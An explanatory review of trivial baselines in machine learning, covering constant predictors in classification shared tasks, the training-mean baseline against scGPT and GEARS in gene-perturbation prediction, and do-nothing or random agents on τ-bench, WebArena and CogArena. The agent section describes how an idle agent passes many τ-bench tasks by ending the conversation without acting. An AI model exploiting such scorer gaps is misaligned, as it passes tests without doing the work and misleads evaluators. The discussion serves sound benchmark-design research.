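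The condition about undefined scores matters because a rule for scoring empty predictions can give a constant predictor much of its score. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which systems marked hallucinated passages in answers about images. One baseline marked nothing. The main correlation metric is undefined for an empty prediction, so the organisers scored those cases by whether the system and annotators agreed that a hallucination was present. This baseline therefore gets full marks on every answer without a hallucination, which was 15.5% to 25.5% of the test set depending on the language. For the other two metrics, the rule given in the overview is that "empty predictions or references get 1.0". Taken literally, that would give the baseline a perfect score. The organisers can't have applied it that way, because every competing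 system beat the baselines. The best systems, many of them fine-tuned transformers, beat them by 30 to 40 points.

There is also disagreement about what it means when a model scores below the Dutch Draw baseline. Van de Bijl and colleagues trained five standard classifiers to predict heart disease from a dataset of 303 patients, 139 of them ill. The baseline F1 for the whole dataset is 0.629. (Their text attributes this number to a bank-marketing dataset, but their table gives 0.209 for that one.) A decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier scored below the baseline on the test patients. Neither was trained to maximise F1, but van de Bijl and colleagues consider the comparison fair because the baseline is a minimal requirement for any model.

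A model can score below the F1 floor, which is the score from calling every patient ill, and still have learned something about who is ill. Suppose a model finds half of the ill patients and is right about 80% of those it calls ill. Its F1 is 0.615, below the floor, but its accuracy is 71%, compared with 54% for the majority baseline. Calling more patients ill might raise its F1 above the floor. The condition set by Pries and colleagues, that the developers optimised the model for the same measure, is therefore safer.

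### Where fine-tuned transformers did no better

Fine-tuning usually minimises cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the model gives the right label a low probability. On the 1,000 posts, a model that always gives both labels 50% has an average loss of 0.69, while one that always gives "toxic" 10% has an average loss of 0.33. A model that starts at 50% can therefore more than halve its loss without using the text of the posts, and it may learn little else if there is little training data or the settings are poor.

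*An Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Transformer Framework for Health Misinformation Verification* (2026) reports that, after a few rounds of fine-tuning, the transformer DeBERTa-v3 gave every test case the majority label with high confidence. Its accuracy therefore equalled the majority label's share of the test set, and its kappa was zero. Adding retrieved medical evidence did not change any cell of the confusion matrix. The researchers blame a very small and imbalanced training set, so this is a failure of training and gives little evidence about whether transformers can do the task.

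In *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026), the smaller transformer DistilBERT sorted sentences into three classes, of which "descriptive" was the most common. Its first version had a macro-F1 of 0.250, below the 0.333 expected from random labels in the right proportions. A second version, with a lower learning rate, a longer text window and extra weight on the rare classes, reached 0.539. The improvement again suggests that the first version's training failed, but the three changes were made together, so their separate effects are unknown. DistilBERT also received preprocessed syntactic patterns instead of the kind of sentences it was pretrained on. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.942.

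A model that gives nearly every input the same label can still have the highest accuracy in a comparison. *Decoding Market Emotions in Cryptocurrency Tweets via Predictive Statement Classification* (2026) compares five transformers on an unbalanced set of tweets, in a task that appears to have two labels. XLM-RoBERTa had the highest accuracy of the five, 64.9%, and the lowest macro-F1, 0.430. Its average recall over the classes was 0.518, and a constant predictor would get 0.5, so it probably gave nearly every tweet the same label. On a harder task with three labels, RoBERTa-base had a macro-F1 of 0.329, again no better than labels drawn at random in the same proportions as the classes. The cause here seems to be the imbalance, to which the paper also attributes the low scores on the harder task.

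*Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (2025) shows how often this happens in a competition with many teams. The competition's five tracks used replies by AI and human tutors to pupils' mistakes in mathematics. In four tracks, systems judged each reply with the label "yes", "to some extent" or "no", and in the fifth they named which of nine tutors had written it. Most of the leading teams prompted or fine-tuned language models. The last column counts teams on the main leaderboard, which ranks them by macro-F1.

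| Track | Majority baseline, accuracy | Majority baseline, macro-F1 | Best macro-F1 | Teams below the baseline's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tutor identify the mistake? | 73.6% | 0.283 | 0.718 | 3 of 44 |
| Does the tutor locate it? | 58.1% | 0.245 | 0.598 | 2 of 32 |
| Does the tutor give guidance? | 53.1% | 0.231 | 0.583 | 0 of 36 |
| Can the pupil act on the reply? | 49.2% | 0.220 | 0.709 | 0 of 30 |
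| Which tutor wrote it? | 12.4% | 0.024 | 0.970 | 0 of 20 |

The majority baseline's accuracy equals the share of the most common label, and teams scored below it only on the two most imbalanced tracks. No team scored below the baseline on macro-F1, but its macro-F1 is easy to beat. The last-placed team on the second track beat it with a macro-F1 of 0.304, which is still lower than the 0.333 for random labels.

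The teams that scored below the constant on accuracy seem to have done so for different reasons. On the first track, the team Promptly Educated reached 71.0% accuracy, 2.6 points below the constant, but its macro-F1 was 0.620 against the constant's 0.283. The organisers also scored every system with "yes" and "to some extent" merged into one label. With this scoring, the team reached 92.2% and the constant 82.6%, so most of the team's errors were between two labels that even a careful annotator might confuse. Three of the four replies that no team classified correctly had the label "to some extent". The team's low accuracy therefore seems to reflect a vague boundary between labels more than a failure to learn. It also had little reason to optimise for accuracy, since macro-F1 decided the ranking. Another of the three teams stayed below the constant even with the labels merged, at 73.8%, so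 the vague boundary is a less likely explanation for its result.

A constant predictor's accuracy can differ between splits of the same dataset. On the guidance track with merged labels, it was 77.1% on the development data and 66.5% on the test data. A team that used the development figure as its baseline for the test data would have set the baseline more than ten points too high.

On a small test set, a narrow gap between a model and the constant baseline may also be noise. *Train After You Measure* (2026) fine-tuned models to sort one person's email and tested them on about 135 messages, where always predicting the most common message type is right 58.5% of the time. The simple classifier used for comparison had a 95% interval from 65.3% to 80.1%. That is entirely above the baseline, but an interval 15 points wide could easily hide a real difference between two models. On three yes/no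 decisions that trigger an assistant's actions, where constant prediction is right 82.7% of the time, the fine-tuned models trailed the simple classifier however many labels they had. One suspected reason is that the common classes dominated the fine-tuning loss, while the simple classifier gave each class equal weight. Another is that the training pool held only 7 offers and 8 spam messages.

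## Predicting the average in gene-expression experiments

When the answer is a number instead of a label, the natural constant prediction is the average of the training data. In gene-expression experiments, this training-mean baseline has matched or beaten large fine-tuned transformers. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether this result is due to weak models or flawed metrics.

### Why the mean is the constant to beat

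Suppose that a predictor gives the same value $c$ for all of $n$ true values $y_i$, whose average is $\bar{y}$. Its total squared error splits into two parts:

$$\sum_i (y_i - c)^2 = \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2 + n(c - \bar{y})^2.$$

The first part does not depend on $c$, and the second is zero only when $c = \bar{y}$, so the mean has a lower squared error than any other constant. For the values 2, 3, 5 and 10, always predicting the mean of 5 gives a total squared error of 38. Always predicting 4 gives 42, which is higher by $4 \times (4-5)^2 = 4$.

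$R^2$ is the share of squared error that a model removes compared with always predicting the mean $\bar{y}$, so an $R^2$ of 0.3 means 30% less squared error.

The same algebra explains how a large model can end up predicting a constant. If a network is trained to minimise squared error and extracts no useful information from its input, its best prediction is always the training mean.

### Switching genes off and up

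A cell copies its active genes into RNA, and the number of copies shows how active each gene is. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts these copies for thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells. In a Perturb-seq experiment, researchers first use the gene-targeting tool CRISPR to turn one gene down or up in each cell, a change they call a perturbation. They then average the measurements across cells that received the same perturbation to get a profile, which lists the average activity of every gene, usually on a logarithmic scale.

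The task is to predict the gene-expression profile for a perturbation that is missing from the training data. Experiments are slow and expensive, so drug developers would like to use a model to choose which ones to run. Two transformers used for this task, scGPT and scFoundation, are pretrained on the gene activity of more than 10 million cells and then fine-tuned on perturbation data. GEARS, a smaller neural network, uses a graph of known relations between genes instead of pretraining.

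For this task, the training-mean baseline averages the perturbed profiles in the training set, gene by gene, and predicts that average for every new perturbation. Some papers use "mean" for a different baseline. *PerturbDiff* (2026) compares averages over all cells, over cells of one type, over cells from one experimental batch, and over cells with the same perturbation. The last did best, and the paper reports it as "Mean". It gives each perturbation its own prediction, so it uses the input, and it works only for perturbations already measured in other cells.

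Comparing predicted and measured profiles directly is not very informative, because some genes are always very active and others almost silent. Any sensible prediction gets this pattern right. Researchers therefore often subtract the average profile of the control cells, which received no perturbation, and correlate the changes:

$$\text{Pearson delta} = r(\hat{y}_p - y_c,\; y_p - y_c).$$

Here $y_p$ is the measured profile for perturbation $p$, $\hat{y}_p$ is the predicted profile, $y_c$ is the control profile and $r$ is the Pearson correlation across genes. A correlation of 1 means that the predicted changes are exactly proportional to the real ones, even if the predictions are all far too small.

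### The mean against scGPT and scFoundation

In *Benchmarking foundation cell models for post-perturbation RNA-seq prediction*, Csendes, Sanz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned both transformers as the models' developers recommend and tested them on perturbations absent from training. They used four standard datasets, two of them from a single study of the human cell lines K562 and RPE1. They compared the transformers with a random forest whose input was a description of the perturbed gene from Gene Ontology, a catalogue of known gene functions. The scores are Pearson deltas.

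| Dataset | Perturbations | Training mean | scGPT | scFoundation | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adamson | 87 | 0.711 | 0.641 | 0.552 | 0.739 |
| Norman | 284 | 0.557 | 0.554 | 0.459 | 0.586 |
| Replogle K562 | 1,093 | 0.373 | 0.327 | 0.269 | 0.480 |
| Replogle RPE1 | 1,544 | 0.628 | 0.596 | 0.471 | 0.648 |

The training mean beat scFoundation on every dataset and scGPT on three, and it nearly tied with scGPT on Norman. All the models had correlations above 0.95 on the raw expression profiles, so Csendes and colleagues disregarded that metric.

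scGPT did better than the mean when they scored only the 20 genes that changed most. But those 20 often include the perturbed gene itself, whose activity changes because the experimenters changed it, and scGPT receives the name of that gene as input. Its score on this measure fell when they removed the perturbed gene from the list.

The transformers had learned something useful about genes, but fine-tuning did not make good use of it. When the random forest received scGPT's internal representations of the perturbed genes instead of the Gene Ontology descriptions, it scored 0.727, 0.583, 0.421 and 0.635, better than the fine-tuned scGPT on all four datasets.

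Csendes and colleagues suggest that the mean does well because the perturbations have similar effects. The Adamson experiment targeted genes involved in one part of the cell, the endoplasmic reticulum, and the changes caused by a pair of perturbations typically correlate at 0.662. In the K562 data, which cover a much wider range of genes, the typical correlation is 0.117. The best model they tested scored 0.107 higher than the mean on K562 but only 0.028 higher on Adamson, where there is little left to predict once the average is known.

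### Three simple opponents

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep models, including scGPT, scFoundation and GEARS. Three were not designed for the task and needed an added linear layer to produce predictions. The researchers asked the models' original developers to check the code used to run the models for mistakes.

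Their first test used pairs of genes. The Norman experiment turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models saw all the single perturbations and half of the pairs, and then predicted the other half, over five random splits. Two baselines competed with them. "No change" always predicts the control profile. The additive baseline adds up the two changes measured for the single genes:

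$$\hat{y}_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_c.$$

The additive baseline has no fitted parameters, but its predictions depend on which two genes are involved. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline.

Adding two genes' separate effects cannot predict interactions, the cases in which their combined effect differs from that sum. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. They counted a model as predicting an interaction when its prediction was far enough from the sum. By this rule, the "no change" baseline predicts an interaction wherever the sum is large, and it always predicts that the genes dampen each other. None of the deep models identified interactions better than this baseline. They also mostly predicted dampening, and their rare predictions that two genes would reinforce each other were usually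 wrong.

This is partly because several models' predictions were also nearly constant. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT and two other transformers did not vary across perturbations, and those of GEARS and scFoundation varied much less than the real data.

The second test used single-gene perturbations absent from training, as in the study by Csendes and colleagues, and included the training mean as a baseline. None of the deep models consistently beat it. A linear model that represents each gene and each perturbation by ten numbers did at least as well. Only a linear model that took its representation of each perturbation from a separate dataset consistently beat everything else. For two of the three test datasets, that separate dataset came from a different cell line. This model had a considerable advantage because it used data on the effects of the same perturbations in another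 experiment.

These results also cast doubt on earlier comparisons. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues note that the linear model in scGPT's original evaluation seems to have predicted "no change" for any unseen gene, which amounts to predicting the control profile. By the identity above, the squared error of that profile exceeds that of the mean by the squared distance between the two. If all perturbed cells differ from control cells in a common way, "no change" is much easier to beat than the mean.

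Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, reached similar conclusions at the drug company Pfizer. Across three datasets, the training mean's Pearson delta was on average 0.07 higher than GEARS's and 0.10 higher than scGPT's. On the 20 most changed genes, scGPT scored 0.04 higher than the training mean, but the difference was not statistically significant.

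They then added one piece of biological knowledge to the mean. Their "CRISPR-informed mean" predicts the training mean for every gene except the perturbed one. For that gene it predicts zero if the experiment turns genes down, and twice the average if it turns them up. With this change, the baseline overtook scGPT on the 20 most changed genes as well, by 0.03 on average.

Wong and colleagues also measured how much pretraining contributed. They fine-tuned scGPT from its pretrained weights and from random weights, ten times on each dataset. The average Pearson deltas differed by 0.004 (P = 0.89). Removing the transformer layers made no significant difference either, and the reduced model trained about 20 times faster. A significance test that pools datasets with different average scores can miss small effects, but a gain of 0.004 would hardly justify pretraining on millions of cells even if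 it were real.

### The reply: a shift that all perturbations share

In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) argue that the mean performs best because of how researchers score predictions. Five of the six co-authors worked at the biotechnology company Shift Bioscience, and the sixth, Bo Wang of the University of Toronto, helped develop scGPT. They had a stake in the answer, but their argument rests on arithmetic and public data that anyone can check.

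Its first part concerns the control cells. Suppose that the change caused by perturbation $p$ is $s + e_p$, where $s$ is a shift common to all perturbed cells and $e_p$ is specific to that perturbation. The specific parts largely cancel out in the average, so the training mean predicts roughly $s$. If $s$ and $e_p$ are uncorrelated across genes, its Pearson delta is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(s)}{\text{Var}(s) + \text{Var}(e_p)}}.$$

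When the shift accounts for half of the variance, a prediction that says nothing about the individual perturbation scores 0.71.

This formula roughly reproduces the results of Csendes and colleagues. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between the changes caused by two perturbations is about $r^2$. On K562, where the typical correlation is 0.117, the formula gives a Pearson delta of 0.34 for the mean, which scored 0.373. On Adamson, the formula gives 0.81 and the mean scored 0.711. Low variety in the data and a shift away from the control cells are therefore largely the same thing.

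In 10,000 simulated datasets, Mejia and colleagues found that the mean's Pearson delta rose with the size of the shift (a correlation of 0.54). When they moved the control profile in two real datasets in steps, from no shift to twice the real one, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.58. The mean also scored higher when there were few control cells. Pearson delta subtracts the same control profile from the prediction and the measurement, so noise in that profile appears in both and raises their correlation.

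The shift is partly biological. Sharma and Zelezniak (2026), in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, describe a common stress response to many perturbations, in which cells grow more slowly and activate stress-response genes. On this point they cite Systema, an evaluation framework that grew out of the finding that simple baselines performed about as well as existing methods, largely because of systematic differences between perturbed and control cells. Some of these differences come from biology and some from which genes the experimenters chose to perturb. A model that predicts the stress response captures a real effect, but that prediction is the same for every perturbed gene, so it doesn't help researchers choose among them.

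Mejia and colleagues propose measuring changes from the average of all perturbed cells instead of from the control cells. The training mean then predicts almost no change, and the shift shared by perturbed cells no longer affects the score. In 2025 workshop slides, Huber's group at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory acknowledges that systematic effects raise the mean's Pearson delta. The group describes the alternative as robust to such effects but harder to interpret, with no obvious baseline.

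### A few changed genes among thousands

The second part of the argument is that the average does well on squared error because most perturbations change few genes, and it is a very good prediction for all the others. *Needles in the Haystack*, a 2026 conference paper on the same problem, says the average is right for the vast majority of genes but wrong for those that matter.

To find out how well a good prediction would score, Mejia and colleagues used a positive control, the "technical duplicate". They randomly split the cells that received a perturbation into two halves and used the average of one half to predict the other. No model can be expected to do much better than a repeat of the experiment, yet on the Replogle data the technical duplicate came last on ordinary squared error, behind the training mean and even the control profile.

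Simple numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that a perturbation changes 25 of 8,192 genes by one unit each, and that random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 affects every gene in each half. The expected total squared errors are:

| Prediction | All 8,192 genes | The 25 changed genes |
|---|---|---|
| Training mean (assumed free of noise) | 107 | 25.3 |
| Technical duplicate | 164 | 0.5 |

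The duplicate is almost perfect on the genes that changed, but it adds noise on the 8,167 genes that did not change. The mean adds very little noise because it comes from many more cells.

Mejia and colleagues therefore weight the genes. For each perturbation they compute how strongly each gene differs from its level under all other perturbations, using a $t$-statistic. They take absolute values, rescale them to run from 0 to 1, square them and divide by their sum. The weighted squared error is then

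$$\text{WMSE} = \sum_i w_i (y_{p,i} - \hat{y}_{p,i})^2,$$

where $i$ runs over the genes. They also define a weighted $R^2$ on changes from the average perturbed profile:

$$R^2_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i(\hat{u}_i - u_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i(u_i - \bar{u})^2}, \qquad \bar{u} = \sum_i w_i u_i.$$

Here $u_i$ is the real change of gene $i$ and $\hat{u}_i$ is the predicted change. Always predicting the average gives $\hat{u}_i = 0$ for every gene, so the numerator is $\sum_i w_i u_i^2$. Because the weights add up to 1, the denominator equals $\sum_i w_i u_i^2 - \bar{u}^2$, which cannot be larger than the numerator. The fraction is therefore at least 1, and the score is at most 0.

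The mean therefore falls to null performance by construction. This is a sensible property for a metric, but the results support the deep models only if they score above zero themselves. The technical duplicate did score above zero, and it ranked first once the genes were weighted.

Mejia and colleagues retrained only one deep model, GEARS. When trained with ordinary squared error, it had a median $R^2_w$ of −0.068 on pairs of genes whose single effects were in the training data. Training with the weighted error raised this to 0.555, close to the duplicate. Using the same weights for training and testing could inflate the score, but an unweighted correlation over the changed genes showed the same trend. The improvement was smaller on genes absent from training, the task where the mean had beaten scGPT. There, the retrained GEARS beat the mean when the comparison included only the 5% of perturbations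 with the most changed genes.

Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, extended the comparison to 14 datasets and 13 metrics. Miller, who worked at Shift Bioscience, was also one of the two lead authors on the earlier paper. They judged each metric by how well it separates positive from negative controls, and found that squared error and Pearson delta often separate them poorly. On the metrics that separate them well, deep models beat the mean, the control profile and linear baselines, and in some cases the additive baseline too. Choosing metrics by how well they separate controls is fairer than choosing them by which model wins, because the controls do not depend on any model.

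A metric that scores the mean at chance can still reward another trivial predictor. Wong and colleagues used a ranking score that measures whether the prediction for a perturbation resembles its real profile more than the predictions for other perturbations do. The training mean scores exactly at chance because it predicts the same profile for every perturbation. The CRISPR-informed mean, which differs from it only in the perturbed gene, beat every deep model on all three datasets. Mejia and colleagues' weights may also favor this predictor, because the perturbed gene is often among those that change most.

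### The dispute in 2026

The critics have since softened their position. In the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues (2026) cite the newer work on metrics and write that "we feel the jury is still out on this matter". They recommend choosing metrics to suit the intended application.

Bisht and Agarwal (2026), in *The Metric Picks the Winner*, tried this with drugs instead of genes. They predicted how one type of human cell responds to compounds structurally different from those in the training data. They first scored six predictors using the same weights for every compound, with less weight on noisy genes. Then they used a prediction contest's official metric, which adopts the weights of Mejia and colleagues. Lower errors are better, and ranks are in brackets.

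| Predictor | Error, same weights for all compounds | Error, contest metric |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network on chemical structure | 0.1113 (2) | 0.4977 (1) |
| Neural network with similar compounds added | 0.1123 (3) | 0.5008 (2) |
| Average of the most similar compounds | 0.1166 (6) | 0.5105 (3) |
| Linear model on chemical descriptors | 0.1128 (4) | 0.5109 (4) |
| Linear model on structural fingerprints | 0.1100 (1) | 0.5126 (5) |
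| Training mean | 0.1155 (5) | 0.5390 (6) |

Bisht and Agarwal overstate the change in ranking when they call it almost a reversal. The linear model on fingerprints drops from first to fifth and the average of similar compounds rises from last to third, but the others move by at most one place. The training mean does badly on both metrics. How linear models compare with deep ones does depend on the metric. On the contest metric, the best network's error is only 8% below the training mean's, so even that network predicts little of what is specific to a compound.

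*The Delta Gap* (Gao, 2026) also used Pearson delta to test predictions for genes absent from training. On 509 unseen perturbations of K562 cells, the predictions of GEARS correlated with the raw profiles at 0.977, but its Pearson delta was 0.076. Always predicting the average training change gave a Pearson delta of 0.267. Adding a term to the training objective that penalises a low correlation between predicted and real changes raised the Pearson delta of GEARS to 0.179, still below the average-change baseline. However, the retrained model got the direction of change right for 68% of genes, against 57% for the baseline.

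Gao used only 30 cells per perturbation so that the data would fit on a small graphics card, and the extra noise probably lowers every score. Gao also reports that the retrained model transfers from K562 cells to the Norman data, which Gao describes as a different cell line. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues and Wong and colleagues both say that Norman's cells were also K562, so the model transferred between experiments, not cell lines. Papers on several recent models report Pearson deltas of around 0.7 on K562 data, which Gao attributes mainly to training objectives that target the changes directly. Gao's own version of such an objective reached only 0.179, which suggests that the scores depend heavily on how each paper defines and pools the changes.

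The largest comparison so far, *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 metrics. Its results partly support both sides. During fine-tuning, scGPT's predictions converged on the population average, as expected of a network that minimises squared error and finds little signal. For perturbations of gene pairs, the additive baseline and linear models often beat the deep models when the training data included perturbations of one or both genes alone. But one deep model, PerturbNet, was clearly the best at identifying which genes change. For single-gene perturbations not seen in training, its lists of changed genes overlapped with the real ones by 56% on average, while most other methods failed on several datasets.

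Li and colleagues also show why the metrics disagree. A weak perturbation leaves the profile close to the control, so every model scores well on raw profiles and badly on changes. Strong perturbations have the opposite effect. The choice of datasets can therefore make a model look better or worse.

Simple methods remain competitive at predicting how a perturbation already measured in other cell lines will affect a new one. Sharma and Zelezniak built a linear model, BiPert, that describes each perturbation by a short list of numbers common to all cell lines. Its correlation across four held-out lines was 0.47, higher than that of the other methods that used no outside knowledge about genes. TabICL, a pretrained model for tables, reached 0.48 with such knowledge. The correlation is a version of Pearson delta that uses separate control cells for the prediction and the measurement, so that control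 noise doesn't inflate it. In a related test with few measurements from the new line, averaging a perturbation's effects in the other lines scored 0.320, and an earlier linear method with ten measurements scored 0.322. That average is a stronger baseline than the training mean because it differs for each perturbation.

Deep models can still beat linear ones on the reverse task, identifying the switched-off gene from a cell's profile. When the training data included the same donor under other conditions, the neural network ExPert ranked the right gene among its top ten candidates 75% of the time, compared with 44% for the linear method. On new cell lines, the linear method did better, at 54% to ExPert's 43%.

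### Voting gene by gene

Some researchers turn the task into a yes/no question: does gene $g$ respond when someone perturbs gene $p$? The trivial baseline is then a majority vote for each measured gene, which predicts that the gene will respond to any new perturbation if it responded to most of the training perturbations. Sun, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, tested this on data from four cell lines. The vote alone reached accuracies between 0.62 and 0.80 on curated benchmarks, but its performance fell sharply on the full, unfiltered data. Sun and colleagues conclude that the way a benchmark's examples are selected can inflate model scores. On the unfiltered data, a simple classifier that uses the most similar genes matched methods based on large language models.

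Replacing accuracy with AUROC does not remove the problem. *Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026) uses a baseline that scores each pair of genes by the share of training perturbations to which the measured gene responded. If one measured gene responds to 60 of 100 perturbations and another responds to 2, scoring every pair with the first gene 0.60 and every pair with the second 0.02 gives an AUROC of 0.84 over all 200 pairs, even though the scores ignore which perturbation was applied. Computing AUROC separately for each measured gene would solve this, because the baseline gives all pairs with the same measured gene the same score and so gets exactly 0.5.

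### Model, data or metric

When a constant beats a trained model, the model, the data or the metric may be at fault, and the experiments above suggest ways to tell which.

A positive control tests the metric by using half of the cells from an experiment to predict the other half. If this prediction scores worse than the training mean, an excellent model could too. Ordinary squared error over all genes fails this test on the Replogle data, so scoring worse than the mean there is weak evidence that a model is bad.

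Researchers can test the data by checking how much the perturbations differ from one another and how far any predictor improves on the mean. On Adamson, the random forest's lead of 0.028 may be close to the largest possible under Pearson delta. If so, the benchmark cannot separate good models from mediocre ones.

When a model scores below the mean but another predictor beats the mean on the same data and metric, the model is the most likely cause. On K562, the random forest had a Pearson delta of 0.480, the mean 0.373 and scGPT 0.327. The shared shift raised the mean's score, but scGPT could have learned that shift too, and the random forest's score shows that Pearson delta can reflect more than the shift. This is the strongest evidence that the metric alone doesn't explain scGPT's low score, but it does not show which part of scGPT failed. Fine-tuning may have used the wrong objective, as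 Gao's experiment with GEARS shows that changing the objective can more than double Pearson delta.

A model that loses to the mean on squared error may also simply exaggerate. Let $e$ be the real difference between a profile and the mean, and $d$ the difference that the model predicts. If a researcher shrinks the model's predictions towards the mean by a factor $a$ between 0 and 1, the squared error becomes

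$$|e - a d|^2 = |e|^2 - 2a\, e \cdot d + a^2 |d|^2.$$

Predicting the mean alone gives an error of $|e|^2$. If $e \cdot d$ is positive, which means the model's predicted differences from the mean point in roughly the right direction, a small enough positive $a$ gives a lower error. Researchers can choose $a$ on validation data. If no amount of shrinking helps, the predicted differences contain no useful information by this measure.

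The winning constant has little practical use. Wong and colleagues note that even their CRISPR-informed mean cannot represent how one gene affects another, and that it does not apply when the target is unknown, as is often the case with drugs. A company deciding which of 1,000 genes to study next would get essentially the same prediction for all of them.

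## Agents that do nothing or act at random

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, for example by calling tools or clicking through websites. The agent equivalent of a constant predictor is a do-nothing agent, which ends every task immediately without acting. A random agent, the equivalent of random guessing, picks a permitted action at random at each step. Both can score well above zero because many agent benchmarks grade the final result, such as the state of a database, a file or a short reply. A do-nothing agent produces the correct result on any task where nothing should change.

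### The refund that should be refused

τ-bench tests customer-service agents for a shop and an airline, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A second language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing the company's database. According to the paper that introduced the benchmark, *τ-Bench*, the scorer compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct final state. In some tasks the agent's messages must also contain a certain text, such as a number.

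In one airline task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking and refuse if the ticket is non-refundable. Refusing doesn't change the database, and the task doesn't require the agent to say anything specific, so the scorer checks only that the database is unchanged. An agent that ends the conversation immediately passes without reading the booking or the policy.

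*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6.0% of the retail tasks. The paper compares this with a GPT-4o agent that solved 35% of the airline tasks. An agent that does nothing except print the whole database scores slightly higher, at 40% and 9.6%, because the printout sometimes contains the required text.

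The idle agent looks even better when each task is run several times. τ-bench reports $\text{pass}^k$, the probability that an agent passes a task in all of $k$ independent trials. If an agent passes task $i$ with probability $p_i$, then over $N$ tasks

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^k.$$

For the do-nothing agent, every $p_i$ is 0 or 1, so its score is 38% for any $k$. Real agents are inconsistent, and their scores fall as $k$ rises. The table compares the do-nothing agent with three results from the airline leaderboard in the *τ-bench* README.

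| Agent | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 46.0% | 32.6% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 27.3% | 20.0% |
| Do-nothing agent | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.5% | 14.0% | 10.0% |

On that leaderboard, the idle agent would rank third when agents are scored on a single trial and first when they are scored on two or more. GPT-4o scores higher there than the 35% that Zhu and colleagues cite, so it beats the idle agent on single trials in the leaderboard run but not in the run they cite.

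The same figures show that real agents often fail tasks that an idle agent passes. Claude's 22.5% is about 11 of the 50 tasks. Even if all of those were among the 19 that need no change, Claude would have passed all four trials on only about 59% of the 19. On the rest, it changed something it should have left alone in at least one trial. Refusing correctly therefore takes skill, but an idle agent gets full marks for it. As with Finley's tornado forecasts, an agent that scores below the constant strategy can still be useful, because the idle agent never books a flight.

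The floor matters much less on the retail tasks, where models score far above 6%. In early 2025, Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Retail* leaderboard listed GPT-4o mini at 43.5% and GPT-4.5 at 70.4%. The floor is similarly low on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Zhu and colleagues report that a do-nothing agent passes 4.4% of it, because the right answer to some tasks is "N/A" and the language model that grades them marks an empty reply as correct. Neither benchmark had reported a trivial agent's score.

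### Whether later versions fixed it

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested τ-bench's official scorer on recorded conversations. The scorer passed a correct conversation and failed the same one after they corrupted one change to the database. It also failed a conversation with a wrong required answer. Yet an empty run passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%. Zhu and colleagues found 6.0%, or about seven tasks. Edits to the task files between the two tests or different ways of running an empty agent could explain the difference.

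The maintainers have since released two successors, τ²-bench in 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026. They now mark the original code as outdated, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. The README of the current version, *tau2 bench*, lists more than 75 task fixes, such as removing incorrect expected actions and clarifying ambiguous instructions. The fixes draw on *SABER* (2025), which found contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks and retail customers who ask to pay "with the credit card" when they have several on file.

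Flaws like these lower the score that a good agent can reach. The score that an idle agent gets is a separate problem, which the README's list of fixes does not mention. Some fixes could raise that score, because an idle agent may start to pass a task that loses its only expected action. Running a do-nothing agent on the current tasks would take little effort and show what an idle agent scores now. The original tasks are still in use, for example in *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to call tools.

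Deleting the no-change tasks would be a poor fix, because companies need agents that refuse improper requests. A scorer could require evidence that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer why it was refusing. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) instead pairs each of 96 retail tasks that the agent cannot properly complete with a similar task that it can. An idle agent cannot pass both tasks in a pair, but this helps only if researchers score the pairs together or report the two kinds of task separately. If they pooled all 209 tasks and checked only the database, an idle agent would pass 96, or 46%.

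### Random play in psychology experiments

Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CogArena*, had agents take part in ten behavioural experiments in a web browser, including a memory test, a foraging game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each session receives a composite score from 0 to 100:

$$\text{score} = 100\,(0.15\,C + 0.35\,A + 0.50\,B).$$

$C$ measures whether the agent completed the experiment, and $A$ measures its accuracy relative to people in earlier studies. $B$ measures whether the agent's data show patterns typical of people, such as remembering the first items on a list better than those in the middle. Two experiments have no accuracy score, so their weight for $A$ goes to $B$ and $C$.

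The random agent contains no language model and presses a random valid key on every trial. Over ten sessions of each experiment, its mean composite score was 31.3, ranging from 23.9 on the memory test to 40.9 on the repeated games. More than half of those 31.3 points were for finishing, which a script that keeps pressing keys always does. Its accuracy was low (0.159), and it scored 0.184 on the human patterns.

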